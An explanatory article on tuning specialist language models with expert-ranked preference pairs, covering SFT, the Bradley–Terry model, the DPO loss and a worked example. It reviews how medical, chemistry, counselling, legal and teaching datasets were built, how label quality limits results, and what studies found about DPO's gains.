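# Tuning specialist language models on expert-ranked outputs, and how label quality limits the result

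## What is a preference pair, and how does a model learn from one?

Preference tuning adapts a language model, a program that writes text by predicting it one fragment at a time, to the judgements of people who compare outputs. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two outputs, the better one labelled "preferred" (many papers use "chosen") and the other "rejected". Developers of general chatbots collect these labels from users and paid annotators. In medicine, chemistry or counselling, a lay reader often cannot tell a sound answer from a fluent wrong one, so developers turn to experts. In some projects the experts write the outputs themselves, while in others they only choose between texts that models wrote or check choices that somebody else made.

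On MedArena, a website where clinicians put their own questions to two unnamed models at once, a clinician asked a pathology question about an abnormal inclusion in a cell. Model A identified it as a neurofibrillary tangle, a protein deposit typical of Alzheimer's disease. Model B described a balloon-shaped inclusion that was not there. The clinician chose A because the inclusion was flame-shaped and took up basic dye, as such tangles do. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 1,571 votes of this kind to rank commercial models and did not train on them, but the record has the form that preference tuning needs, with two model outputs ranked by one clinician.

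A preference pair doesn't record the clinician's reason, so a vote for the right diagnosis looks the same as a vote for the tidier layout. Most voters on MedArena gave no reason anyway. Wu and colleagues received reasons for 153 votes, of which about a third cited depth and detail and about a fifth cited accuracy. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) gives more information about each vote, because its clinicians chose between two model-written answers without knowing which model wrote which and also scored each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria. Across about 5,160 comparisons, the preferred answer had a lower harmlessness score than the rejected one in 4% and the same score in another 42%. Two safe answers should tie on harmlessness, but in those cases something other than the harmlessness score decided the vote.

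What "better" means also depends on what the experts were asked. For *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024), physicians read a consultation and picked the best and worst of three model-written notes. They were told to ignore errors of medical knowledge as long as the conversation contained the information. A model tuned on the resulting pairs learns to follow the conversation faithfully but doesn't learn medicine. Some judgements yield no pair. In the counselling study *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025), experts compared two model-written replies to a client and could declare a draw. One expert did so where a colleague picked the reply that left the client more control. A draw has no winner, so this kind of training can't use whatever the first expert saw wrong with both replies.

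### Imitation, and what it leaves out

Before any comparison, developers usually train on good outputs alone. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The product of these probabilities along an output is the probability of the whole output; in practice one adds their logarithms. SFT adjusts the model's internal weights to make the given output $y$ more probable after the prompt $x$, by minimising

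$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the output. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, describe this as training the model to mimic reference answers.

Training a model to imitate example answers can fail to improve its answers to new questions. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model on 9,000 answers that GPT-5.1 had written to 3,000 questions from HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers to health questions against written criteria. The model's score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but it showed no lasting gain on 2,000 questions held back from training. Lyu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on written criteria rather than preference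 pairs, so their pilot shows a weakness of imitation but doesn't show that preference pairs would have fixed it.

One argument for comparisons is that SFT cannot mark an output as bad. *UltraReporter for transforming spoken diagnostic cues into structured ultrasound reports* gives an example of an error that good outputs alone may not remove. A physician dictates that the gallbladder is enlarged, mentions gallstones, and then gives a size of 8.6 x 4.6 without saying what it refers to. A colleague would know from the context and the numbers that it is the size of the gallbladder, but a model after SFT may attach it to the stones. The developers therefore paired the true report, as the preferred output, with the model's own faulty report, as the rejected one. A software evaluator, not a physician, picked out the faulty reports. When the two reports in a pair otherwise match, the error is the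 only difference between them.

The other argument is that comparing answers takes experts less time than writing them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, observe that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Clinicians on MedArena took a median of 55 seconds over a pair, though the mean was two and a half minutes. In the ClinAlign project, three physicians labelled each of 7,034 pairs and others reviewed grading criteria for them. This took 632 hours in total, or a little over five minutes a pair. Neither project timed the same physicians writing full answers, so how much time comparison saves is unknown, though it would be surprising if writing were faster.

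### From choices to scores

A choice says which output won and nothing about the margin. To train on choices, one needs a rule that connects them to a quantity. The usual rule dates from 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a method for ranking items from paired comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model each item has a hidden score $s$, and the probability that A beats B is the logistic function, written $\sigma$, of the difference between their scores:

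$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

If two outputs have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Experts will therefore sometimes choose the lower-scoring output, most often when the scores are close, and the model treats these choices as chance. It also makes the stronger assumption that one number per output is enough. This implies that if experts usually prefer A to B and B to C, they must usually prefer A to C. That may not hold for clinicians who value thoroughness in one comparison and caution in the next.

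The older way to use this rule is to fit a reward model, typically a language model altered to return a single number for a prompt and an output. Developers train it to score preferred outputs above rejected ones by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, where $r$ is the score, $y_w$ the preferred ("winning") output and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one. The language model then generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards higher scores. A penalty with strength $\beta$ keeps the language model close to a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. Without the penalty, the language model can drift into strange text that the reward model scores too highly because its training data contained nothing similar. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

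### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), rests on a piece of algebra that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also sets out. For any given reward $r$, the best model under the penalised objective has a known form. It takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that they sum to one. Solving that formula for $r$ gives

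$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, the rescaling factor, because computing it would mean summing over every possible output. But it depends only on the prompt. The two outputs in a pair share a prompt, the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their scores, and so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing but the pair and two models:

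$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l), \qquad \hat r_w = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big],$$

with $\hat r_l$ defined in the same way for the rejected output $y_l$, and the loss averaged over all pairs in the dataset. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the model as SFT left it. The bracket measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much likelier an output has become since the start of training. Multiplied by $\beta$, it serves as an implicit reward for that output, and the difference between the two rewards is the margin. The loss is small when the margin is large and positive.

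As in the penalty, a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference. The preferred output has an 88% chance of winning when the margin reaches 2. To reach that margin, the log-probabilities of the two outputs must move apart by 20 if $\beta$ is 0.1, but only by 4 if it is 0.5. *DxDirector*, an account of a diagnostic model, gives the usual range as 0.1 to 0.5, and Savage and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

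Fan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise*, used DPO with a β of 0.1 to teach a general open model, Mistral 7B, to rewrite nurses' notes on heart-failure patients. They ranked texts by source, placing expert-verified rewrites by a GPT model above Mistral's outputs and the nurses' original notes. One pass over 21,210 pairs took one to two hours on a single graphics processor. That is little compute, but SFT needs even less, because DPO processes two outputs per example and also needs the reference model's probabilities. In a summarisation task, Savage and colleagues needed about 50 minutes for a thousand steps of SFT and 160 minutes for the same number of DPO steps.

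The gradient of the loss, which determines how each training step changes the weights, shows what a pair does to the model:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta \, \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big],$$

with $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ for the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected outputs. Training steps go against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the preferred output up and the rejected output down. The factor $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ sets how hard. It is near 0 for a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, one half at the outset, when the model and its reference are identical, and near 1 when the model has the pair firmly the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting can make the model's text degenerate.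 Over a whole dataset, the model that minimises the loss favours outputs that are common among the preferred and rare among the rejected, as Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, proved.

### One pair, worked through

This example uses the pathology pair again, with invented log-probabilities for the two answers. They are negative because even a likely paragraph has a tiny probability.

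| | Preferred output (tangle) | Rejected output (balloon) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −42 | −40 |
| Model in training | −38 | −44 |
| Change | +4 | −4 |

The reference model assigned a somewhat higher probability to the wrong answer, and training has reversed this. The changes differ by 4 − (−4) = 8. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin is 0.8, the logistic function of 0.8 is 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. At the start of training, the margin was 0 and the loss was log 2, which by coincidence is also about 0.69.

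Now suppose that the clinician clicked the wrong button, making the balloon the preferred output and the tangle the rejected one. The margin becomes −0.8, its logistic value 0.31, and the loss 1.17. The next training step then makes the invented inclusion more likely and the correct diagnosis less likely. The reversed pair also has about 2.2 times as much weight in the gradient, 0.69 compared with 0.31 for the correct label. With $\beta$ at 0.5 and the same log-probabilities, the loss would be 0.02 for the correct label and 4.02 for the reversed one, and the ratio of the weights would be about 55. DPO cannot distinguish a pair that the model has yet to learn from a pair whose label is wrong, because it treats both as errors of the model. A wrong label therefore gets more weight the better the model has learned the right answer, although in a large dataset the correct pairs move the model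 in the opposite direction.

DPO measures only how far apart the two answers have moved, so if the log-probabilities of both had fallen, the tangle's by 1 and the balloon's by 9, the difference would still be 8 and the loss still 0.37. "Ranks correctly" means correctly relative to the reference model. Early in training, with the tangle at −41.5 and the balloon at −40.5, the model is still nearly three times as likely to produce the wrong answer as the right one, but the margin is already positive, at 0.1, and the weight on the pair has begun to fall.

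## How are expert preference datasets built?

The DPO loss has the same form regardless of who wrote the two outputs or who chose between them. Dataset builders have used this flexibility mostly to save experts' time. Some show experts two or more candidates and record which one they pick. Others take a text from an expert's ordinary work, label it "preferred", and have a language model write a worse version. The method that takes the least expert time also leaves the ranking to a language model, and experts check only a sample. Researchers describe the resulting datasets in similar terms ("expert-validated", "human-verified"), so readers have to check who wrote and who ranked the outputs.

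### Experts choose between candidates

A drug chemistry study shows this approach in its simplest form, with molecules instead of text. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) wanted to capture how chemists judge which compounds to pursue. Over several months, 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis compared pairs of molecules from ChEMBL, a public database, and gave more than 5,000 answers. The researchers used these answers to train a small neural network, not a language model. The network gives each molecule one score, and training fits the scores to the chemists' choices with the same logistic rule as a reward model.

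Earlier studies asked chemists to rate molecules on a scale or to filter long lists, and mostly found weak agreement. Choung and colleagues partly blame anchoring, in which someone rating a series of molecules fixes on a starting value and adjusts from there, so each rating depends on earlier ones. Chemists don't need a scale if they are asked to choose between two molecules instead.

Choung and colleagues kept the question vague on purpose. They asked chemists to imagine an early screening campaign for an oral small-molecule drug and to say which of two compounds they would follow up. A chemist could decide by resemblance to known drugs, ease of synthesis or gut feeling. The vague question kept answers quick and suited a study of intuition, but it left unclear exactly what the labels measure. The network's learned scores correlated only weakly with standard computed properties, at no more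 than about 0.4. They conclude that the chemists' choices contain information that the standard properties miss. Noise in the answers would also lower these correlations, but the network must have learned more than noise, because it could predict choices that were not in its training data.

The researchers first ran two pilot rounds, with 9 and then 14 chemists. In each round, every chemist answered the same 220 questions, including 20 repeats in a new order and screen position. This let the researchers check whether chemists agreed with one another and with themselves. They also checked whether chemists favoured the left or right of the screen, and found that they did not. After the first round, the chemists complained about "plague vs cholera" pairs, in which both molecules contained groups known to be toxic. The researchers then filtered out problem structures and dropped pairs in which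 both molecules were very flexible or had many fused rings. That left a pool of about 1.8 million molecules.

In the main collection, only one chemist judged each pair, so 5,000 answers covered 5,000 different pairs. With three answers per pair, they would have covered fewer than 1,700. Choung and colleagues thought agreement in the pilots was high enough to justify this. However, the network is trained as if the 35 chemists were a single source, and nobody can find a mistaken answer by comparing it with another chemist's answer for the same pair.

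The researchers first sorted the molecules into 1,000 clusters by structure and paired molecules from different clusters. After that, they used active learning, which selects the next pairs for the experts based on the model's uncertainty. After every 1,000 answers, they drew a large number of possible pairs and ran each through the network 100 times, randomly switching off about a fifth of its units each time. They gave priority to pairs whose predicted difference varied a lot from run to run, since this variation indicated uncertainty. They also allowed only one comparison between any two clusters, which kept a batch from filling up with near-identical pairs.

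Choung and colleagues measured progress by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. They used five-fold cross-validation, training on four-fifths of the pairs and testing on the rest, in rotation. The AUROC rose from about 0.60 with 1,000 pairs to above 0.74 with 5,000 and was still rising when collection stopped. On the pilot pairs, which stayed the same throughout, it rose over the first three batches and then levelled off near 0.75. The researchers suggest that it levelled off because there were few pilot pairs. The cross-validated curve also has a weakness, because active learning changes the mix of test pairs with every batch. More answers would probably have helped, but it's hard to say how much.

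*MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated psychiatric clinic in which a language model interviews artificial patients, orders examinations, writes notes, makes diagnoses and plans treatment. To grade these encounters, the developers trained five judge models, one each for empathy, interviewing, note-writing, diagnostic reasoning and treatment. Each output in the dataset is an evaluation of an encounter, with a written rationale and a score from 1 to 5. Because reading long texts takes more time than looking at two molecules, the developers called on clinicians only for disputed cases.

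Twenty language models played the doctor in 200 cases, three times each, which produced 12,000 encounters. Five large general-purpose models then judged each stage of an encounter against criteria that experts had agreed on. When enough judges gave the same score, their evaluations became examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), without a clinician choosing between them. There were 45,236 of these examples. When the judges disagreed, a clinician read the material and the five evaluations, then picked the evaluation whose score and reasoning fitted best. This produced 3,823 preference pairs, about one for every twelve SFT examples.

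To build preference pairs, Yang and colleagues labeled every evaluation with the same score as the clinician's pick "preferred" and every other one "rejected." A rationale that the clinician had passed over could therefore become a preferred output because its score matched. The clinician also had to pick one even if all five evaluations were poor. Clinicians never saw errors that all five general models shared at this stage, because evaluations the models agreed on went straight into the SFT data.

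Training brought the judges' scores closer to the experts'. On new cases, SFT raised the share of exact matches from 36% to 64%, and DPO on the clinicians' pairs raised it to 79%. The test kept only items to which three experts had given the same score, so it provides little evidence about the disputed cases for which the clinicians were needed. The comparison also didn't include a judge tuned on pairs labelled by a language model, so it is unclear how much the clinicians contributed.

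### An expert's own text against a model's

People building preference datasets can reuse good answers that experts have already written instead of paying for new ones. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test reward models in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking therapy that works on habits of thought and behaviour. Its 118 cases, each with six sessions, come from the American Psychological Association's website, textbooks and DiaCBT, a set of simulated therapy dialogues. Each prompt contains an instruction, a summary of the earlier sessions, a summary of the current session so far and the last few turns of the conversation.

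In the dataset built by Zhou and colleagues, the preferred output is what the counsellor in the case said next. For the rejected output, they instructed one of ten language models to write a reply with one or more of 21 faults. The list of faults came from a review of bad experiences reported by therapy clients, and includes not listening, judging the client and leaving the client confused. The faults had to be subtle enough that only an expert would notice them. The team discarded trivially poor replies, leaving 6,948 pairs.

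Most of these pairs were labelled by who wrote each reply, with the counsellor's marked as preferred, and no expert compared the two. To test the labels, three licensed CBT practitioners each judged 200 random pairs, without the option of a tie, and picked the counsellor's reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them. This is good evidence that the counsellor's reply is usually the better of the two, but weaker evidence that it is good, because the competing replies were designed to be bad.

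"Counsellor" also needs a qualification, because some of the preferred replies come from DiaCBT, which is synthetic, and no therapist ever said them. In the real cases, a person wrote the preferred reply and a language model wrote the rejected one, so a reward model could score well by recognising machine prose. Zhou and colleagues guarded against one such shortcut by removing replies whose length differed greatly from that of the real counsellors' replies, but a length filter doesn't remove differences in style. PRMB is a benchmark, so the risk here is an inflated test score. A model trained on data built the same way might learn the style of the preferred replies rather than their therapeutic content.

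*From Query to Counsel* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JurisCQAD, a legal training dataset built from more than 43,000 questions that people had posted on Chinese legal-advice sites. Experts approved the preferred answers but did not necessarily write them. A language model wrote the rejected answers with deliberate flaws, such as citing the wrong statute. Lu and colleagues describe the reviewers as qualified legal professionals, but all of them belonged to the research team, so their review was not independent. A team member with a bachelor's degree in law supervised them. Preferred answers average 265 tokens and rejected ones 195, so length partly predicts which answer is preferred.

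### A language model ranks, and experts check

Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, built their dataset, PsyCoPref, from model-written replies instead of therapists' replies because real counselling sessions are confidential and therapists differ in skill. They started with 26,483 client messages of 100 to 1,000 characters from existing collections. For each message, they drew four models at random from a pool of 20 and told each to answer as a psychotherapist. GPT-4o then scored the four replies from 1 to 5 on seven principles: empathy, relevance to the client's situation, clarity, avoidance of harm, encouragement of self-exploration, support for the client's autonomy, and sensitivity to how ready the client is to change. Expert judgement entered the ranking through these principles, which specialists in social work and psychiatry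 helped to write.

The overall score of a reply is the average of its seven scores, and two replies form a training pair if their averages differ by at least 1. If the four replies average 4.6, 4.1, 3.4 and 2.9, three of the six possible pairs qualify. The best reply is paired with each of the two worst, and the second-best is paired with the worst.

Averaging can hide a serious fault. A reply that scores 5 on six principles and 1 on avoidance of harm averages 4.4, so it would be preferred over a reply that scores 3 on all seven. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the weight of each principle should ideally depend on the clinical case.

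The threshold of 1 removes most of the possible pairs. Four replies to each of the 23,192 training messages could have formed about 139,000 pairs, but only 34,329 (roughly a quarter) remained. In the test set, where only the best and worst replies to a message could form a pair, 29% of the messages yielded none. Clear gaps make labels more reliable, but the model then trains on few of the close calls where an expert's opinion would be most useful.

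The researchers hired two psychotherapists through the freelance platform Upwork to judge a random 200 of the remaining pairs. One agreed with the labels in 184 cases and the other in 170. The sample included only pairs that had passed the threshold, so it does not show how well GPT-4o ranks closer replies. It is also too small to catch rare errors reliably. A fault that affects one pair in 500 has about a one-in-three chance of appearing among 200 pairs, although the training set would contain around 70 examples of it.

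Checking every pair avoids that problem but yields a much smaller dataset. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for *LegalRewardBench*, a benchmark of mainly Chinese legal tasks. About 30 language models answered the questions. Legal annotators then wrote a rubric, a list of what a sound answer must contain. Fixed rules scored the answers to questions with a checkable result, such as the length of a prison sentence, and a commercial language model scored the others against the rubric. The researchers formed a pair when the better answer led by at least 10% and ranked in the top half. One annotator then examined each pair, and the researchers kept it only if the annotator's verdict matched the automatic one. This left 1,331 pairs.

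Deleting the automatic labels that the legal expert disagreed with removes many wrong labels, but it also removes the cases in which the expert noticed something the automatic scorer had missed. Reversing those labels after a second expert agreed with the first would have kept that information in the benchmark.

### Instructions, ties and blinding

Other dataset builders define the criterion that the Novartis researchers left open. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a general preference dataset, required annotators for its programming part to have work experience in software engineering, and instructed them to consider whether the code had enough comments to be readable and followed established coding styles. Such instructions make the labels easier to interpret, but they also put the guideline writer's priorities above the engineer's, and a model may learn to add comments more readily than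 to write correct code.

Builders can also test annotators before the work begins. For *HPSv3* (2025), a dataset for judging computer-generated images, 20 professional artists labeled 600 pairs of images. Other annotators qualified only if they correctly labeled at least 16 of 20 pairs from this set. Someone who guessed would pass about once in 170 attempts. The artists' taste thus influenced the dataset through the choice of annotators, without the artists having to label the main collection themselves.

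A forced choice always yields a pair, even when the expert sees no difference, and the resulting label looks the same as one from a confident expert. This led to the "plague vs cholera" complaints, which Choung and colleagues handled by removing the pairs in question rather than adding a tie option. The minimum gap in PsyCoPref works as an automatic tie rule, where GPT-4o's output determines what counts as a tie. When Huang and colleagues had 5% of their pairs judged again, two people agreed on 79% of the pairs with ties included and 84% without them.

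That second round was double-blind, which matters more when experts check labels than when they create them. An expert who knows the proposed winner may look for reasons to confirm it, and one who knows a colleague wrote the first answer may judge it more leniently. Screen position can also bias a choice. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the order when their therapists later compared a tuned model's replies with GPT-4o's.

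### Labels per pair, and their cost

With a fixed budget, a builder can collect one label per pair for many pairs or several labels per pair for fewer. The Novartis chemists labelled about 150 pairs each on average, with one label per pair. HelpSteer3-Preference has three to five independent annotators for every item, and the HPSv3 team used 9 to 19 for the parts of its dataset that its own annotators labelled. For training, it kept only pairs on which its measure of annotator confidence exceeded 95%. Few projects could afford to pay doctors or lawyers for that many labels per pair and then discard some of the pairs.

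For PsyCoPref, each therapist received $1,500, or about $60 an hour, which implies 25 hours of work. The fee covered the 200 validation pairs, the later comparisons with GPT-4o and some scoring of single replies. If each therapist judged all 200 pairs in both rounds, a comparison took at most 3 minutes and 45 seconds and cost at most $3.75. At that rate, one therapist label per training pair would have cost up to $129,000 and taken about 2,100 hours.

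The table lists who did what in the six datasets whose construction is fully documented. "Label by design" means that the label came from how the pair was made rather than from a comparison of the two outputs.

| Dataset | Field | Author of preferred output | Author of rejected output | Ranker | Size | Quality check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novartis study (Choung and colleagues) | Medicinal chemistry | None; molecule from a database | None; molecule from a database | One of 35 chemists per pair | Over 5,000 pairs | Two pilot rounds with shared and repeated pairs |
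| MentalHospital (Yang and colleagues) | Psychiatry | Language model | Language model | Clinician, where five model judges disagreed | 3,823 pairs | Tuned judges compared with unanimous expert scores |
| PRMB (Zhou and colleagues) | Talking therapy | Counsellor in the source case, sometimes simulated | Language model told to commit a fault | Label by design | 6,948 pairs | Three practitioners judged 200 pairs; 86%, 92% and 94% matched |
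| JurisCQAD (Lu and colleagues) | Chinese legal advice | Source not specified; experts approved the answer | Language model told to plant flaws | Label by design | Over 43,000 pairs | Reviewers from the research team read the answers |
| PsyCoPref (Zhang and colleagues) | Counselling | Language model | Language model | GPT-4o, using seven principles | 34,329 training and 2,324 test pairs | Two therapists judged 200 pairs; 92% and 85% matched |
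| LegalRewardBench (Huang and colleagues) | Chinese law | Language model | Language model | Fixed rules, or a language model with an expert rubric | 1,331 pairs | One annotator checked every pair; blind second check of 5% |

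## Does tuning on such pairs make a domain model better?

DPO usually starts from an SFT model, so the effect of preference tuning is the difference in performance between the DPO model and that SFT model. A comparison with the untuned model would also include the effect of SFT.

Savage and colleagues made that comparison on four clinical tasks with two general open models, Llama3 8B and Mistral 7B. The training sets ranged from 300 to 4,500 examples. For each task they ran SFT, chose the best version using a separate set of examples, and trained that version further with DPO. Both stages used the same prompts and preferred outputs, so DPO added only the rejected outputs and another round of training.

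The table gives each model's scores before tuning, after SFT, and after DPO. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The patient-message task, known as triage, has two rows because the models made two decisions about each message.

| Task | Preferred output | Rejected output | Llama3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
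| Medical exam questions (accuracy) | Official answer | Random wrong option | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
| Summaries of discharge notes (1 to 5) | GPT-4's summary | Llama 2's summary | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |
| Patient messages: who should reply (F1) | One physician's choice | The other option | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52 or 0.58, 0.66 |
| Patient messages: urgent or not (F1) | One physician's choice | The other option | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |
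| Urinary tract infection or not (F1) | Physician's diagnosis | The other diagnosis | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |

The DPO model beat the SFT model by a statistically significant margin in seven of the ten comparisons. The exceptions were both models on the infection task and Mistral on urgency. The paper gives two different figures for Mistral's SFT score on who should reply.

Few of these gains depended on experts ranking outputs. For the exam questions, Savage and colleagues removed the answer options, so the models had to write an answer. The official answer served as the preferred output and a randomly chosen wrong option as the rejected one. At least two physicians graded each of the models' answers, and the first two agreed on 97.2% of them. For the summaries, GPT-4 wrote the preferred versions, a much smaller model wrote the rejected ones, and GPT-4 graded what the tuned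 models produced. No clinician wrote, ranked or graded any of the summaries, so the rise in Llama3's score from 4.21 to 4.34 may partly reflect a closer resemblance to GPT-4's writing.

The labels for the patient messages did come from an expert. One physician on the team sorted 2,400 messages from Stanford clinics by urgency and by who should reply, and the team left out those that were ambiguous or needed no response. The same physician's decisions served as the answer key, so the scores measure how well a model reproduced one person's decisions on fairly clear cases.

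Each of these decisions had only two options, so the rejected output added no information to the preferred one. If the physician chose "urgent", the rejected output had to be "not urgent". DPO still raised Llama3's score for choosing who should reply from 0.58 to 0.74. Because DPO had no more expert information than SFT, that gain must have come from the way DPO trains or from the additional training. Savage and colleagues trained each model until its validation error levelled off, which makes it less likely that more SFT would have produced the same gain, but they did not run a second round of SFT to check.

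Savage and colleagues propose that SFT strengthens simple word associations, while DPO's negative examples enable "deeper comprehension". This is a conjecture, since they measured scores and not comprehension. It rests largely on the contrast between the harder tasks and the infection task, in which a model had to tell infections from cases with white cells in the urine but no symptoms. But the models already scored 0.98 and 0.97 on that task after SFT, so DPO had almost no room to improve. Mistral's result on urgency also fits the conjecture badly, because they count triage as a complex task.

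*MedLLM* (2026) makes a more modest claim, that DPO sharpens distinctions a model can already make but adds no knowledge. In a very small medical model with about 0.1 billion parameters (adjustable weights), DPO sharply widened the gap between the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers but changed accuracy little. It is not known whether the claim also holds for models 70 or 80 times larger.

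### Adding expert pairs to expert answers

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which experts did far more of the work. Over about a year, seven scholars looked for questions that language models answered badly by the standards of an ethical framework based on Islamic traditions. They compared answers from three models side by side and marked each as great, acceptable or unacceptable. If at least one was unacceptable, they wrote a better answer, edited a model's answer or approved an existing text. Most pairs matched this answer with one the scholars had marked unacceptable. In 91% of the 5,386 pairs, the preferred answer was expert-authored.

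Sencar and colleagues then trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. All three went through SFT and DPO on a large general dataset. The baseline received nothing else. The answers-only model also received 2,782 expert-curated answers during SFT. The answers-and-pairs model received those same answers, and also the expert pairs during DPO. The three senior scholars who had led the project's teams compared the models' outputs on 150 new questions, without knowing which model had written each one.

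The scholars preferred the answers-only model to the baseline in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline in 14.4%. The expert pairs added much less. The scholars preferred the answers-and-pairs model to the answers-only model in 28.0% of judgements and the answers-only model in 20.9%. They called 36% ties and rejected both outputs in another 15%. Sencar and colleagues combined the three votes on each question and found that a difference of this size could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.17). The scholars also hardly agreed on which questions the pairs had helped with. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.036, where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was only 0.18 even for the comparison with the baseline, where the overall result was clear.

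The expert pairs may have had little effect because they contained little new information. Their preferred outputs were mostly answers that the model had already seen during SFT, so only the rejected outputs were new. This explanation is more likely than a shortage of pairs. The pairs made up less than 3% of all the preference data, but the expert answers made up only about 0.1% of the SFT data and had a large effect. The experiment was also small, and all three scholars leaned slightly towards the answers-and-pairs model, so the pairs may still have a modest benefit.

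Output length may explain part of the large effect of the expert answers. The baseline's outputs averaged 152 words and the answers-only model's averaged 340, and the scholars tended to prefer longer outputs. Some of the added length was intended, because the framework calls for context and an account of scholarly disagreement. The answers-and-pairs model's outputs averaged 335 words, so length doesn't explain the small difference between the two tuned models.

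*Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) reports a much larger benefit from rejected outputs. Its dataset covers how people explain events in their lives and how to reframe those explanations. Language models did much of the annotation, with experts in the loop. The experiment compared SFT on the preferred outputs alone with DPO on the full pairs, using an 8-billion-parameter model. The coping score rose from 3.51 to 3.66 with SFT and to 4.21 with DPO. Coherence fell from 4.73 to 4.54 with SFT but rose to 4.82 with DPO.

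Two features of the design make the advantage hard to interpret. A small language model, Qwen 3.5-9B, gave all the scores, and no expert checked them. The two runs also used identical training settings, which may have favoured one method. Sencar and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each training step) 15 times higher for SFT than for DPO. If SFT and DPO work best at such different rates, a shared rate is likely to suit one of them poorly.

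### Feedback for students

In medicine or ethics, developers usually want a model to meet a standard broader than one team's preferences. But a university course has its own terminology and way of explaining things, so learning the staff's preferences can be a goal in itself. Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (2025), in *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, collected such preferences while teaching assistants marked homework in a large probability course. For each answer, they saw two suggested comments, one from GPT-4o and one from a tuned model, and could pick one, edit one or write their own.

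If the assistant chose a suggested comment and left it unchanged, that comment became the preferred output and the other suggestion became the rejected one. If the assistant edited a suggestion or wrote a new comment, the result was two pairs, with the assistant's text preferred to each suggestion. Woodrow and colleagues produced the first tuned model with SFT on comments from earlier runs of the course. After each assignment, they tuned Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on an average of 1,408 examples and deployed the new version for the next assignment.

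Assistants wrote their own comments 71% of the time on the first assignment and between 49% and 69% of the time on three of the four later ones (technical faults affected the other). Each comment they wrote themselves produced two training pairs, so at least four-fifths of the pairs from the first assignment compared a person's comment with a model's, rather than two comments written by models.

In a controlled test, ten current or former course staff compared comments on three problems without knowing their source. They preferred the DPO model's comment in 56.8% of cases and GPT-4o's in 40.2%, and found neither suitable in the remaining 3%. On a five-point scale for insight, the DPO model averaged 3.13, the SFT model 2.82 and GPT-4o 2.79. Staff who chose the DPO model's comments described them as more specific to the problem and more encouraging. Those who chose GPT-4o's found them clearer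 and more concise.

This is good evidence that a small model tuned on one course's data can suit its staff better than a much larger general model. It is weaker evidence that DPO did better than SFT. The staff compared each tuned model with GPT-4o but didn't compare the two directly. The DPO model also learned from the newer preferences from marking, while the SFT model had only older comments. A fair test would have given both methods the assistants' newest comments.

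In an automatic evaluation, again with GPT-4o as the judge, the DPO model scored higher than the teachers for correctness (0.93 against 0.85) and positive tone. For suggesting improvements, however, it scored 0.16, below GPT-4o at 0.23 and the teachers at 0.32. If these scores are accurate, the model had learned to imitate the teachers' encouragement better than their advice, although some of the human evaluators praised its suggestions.

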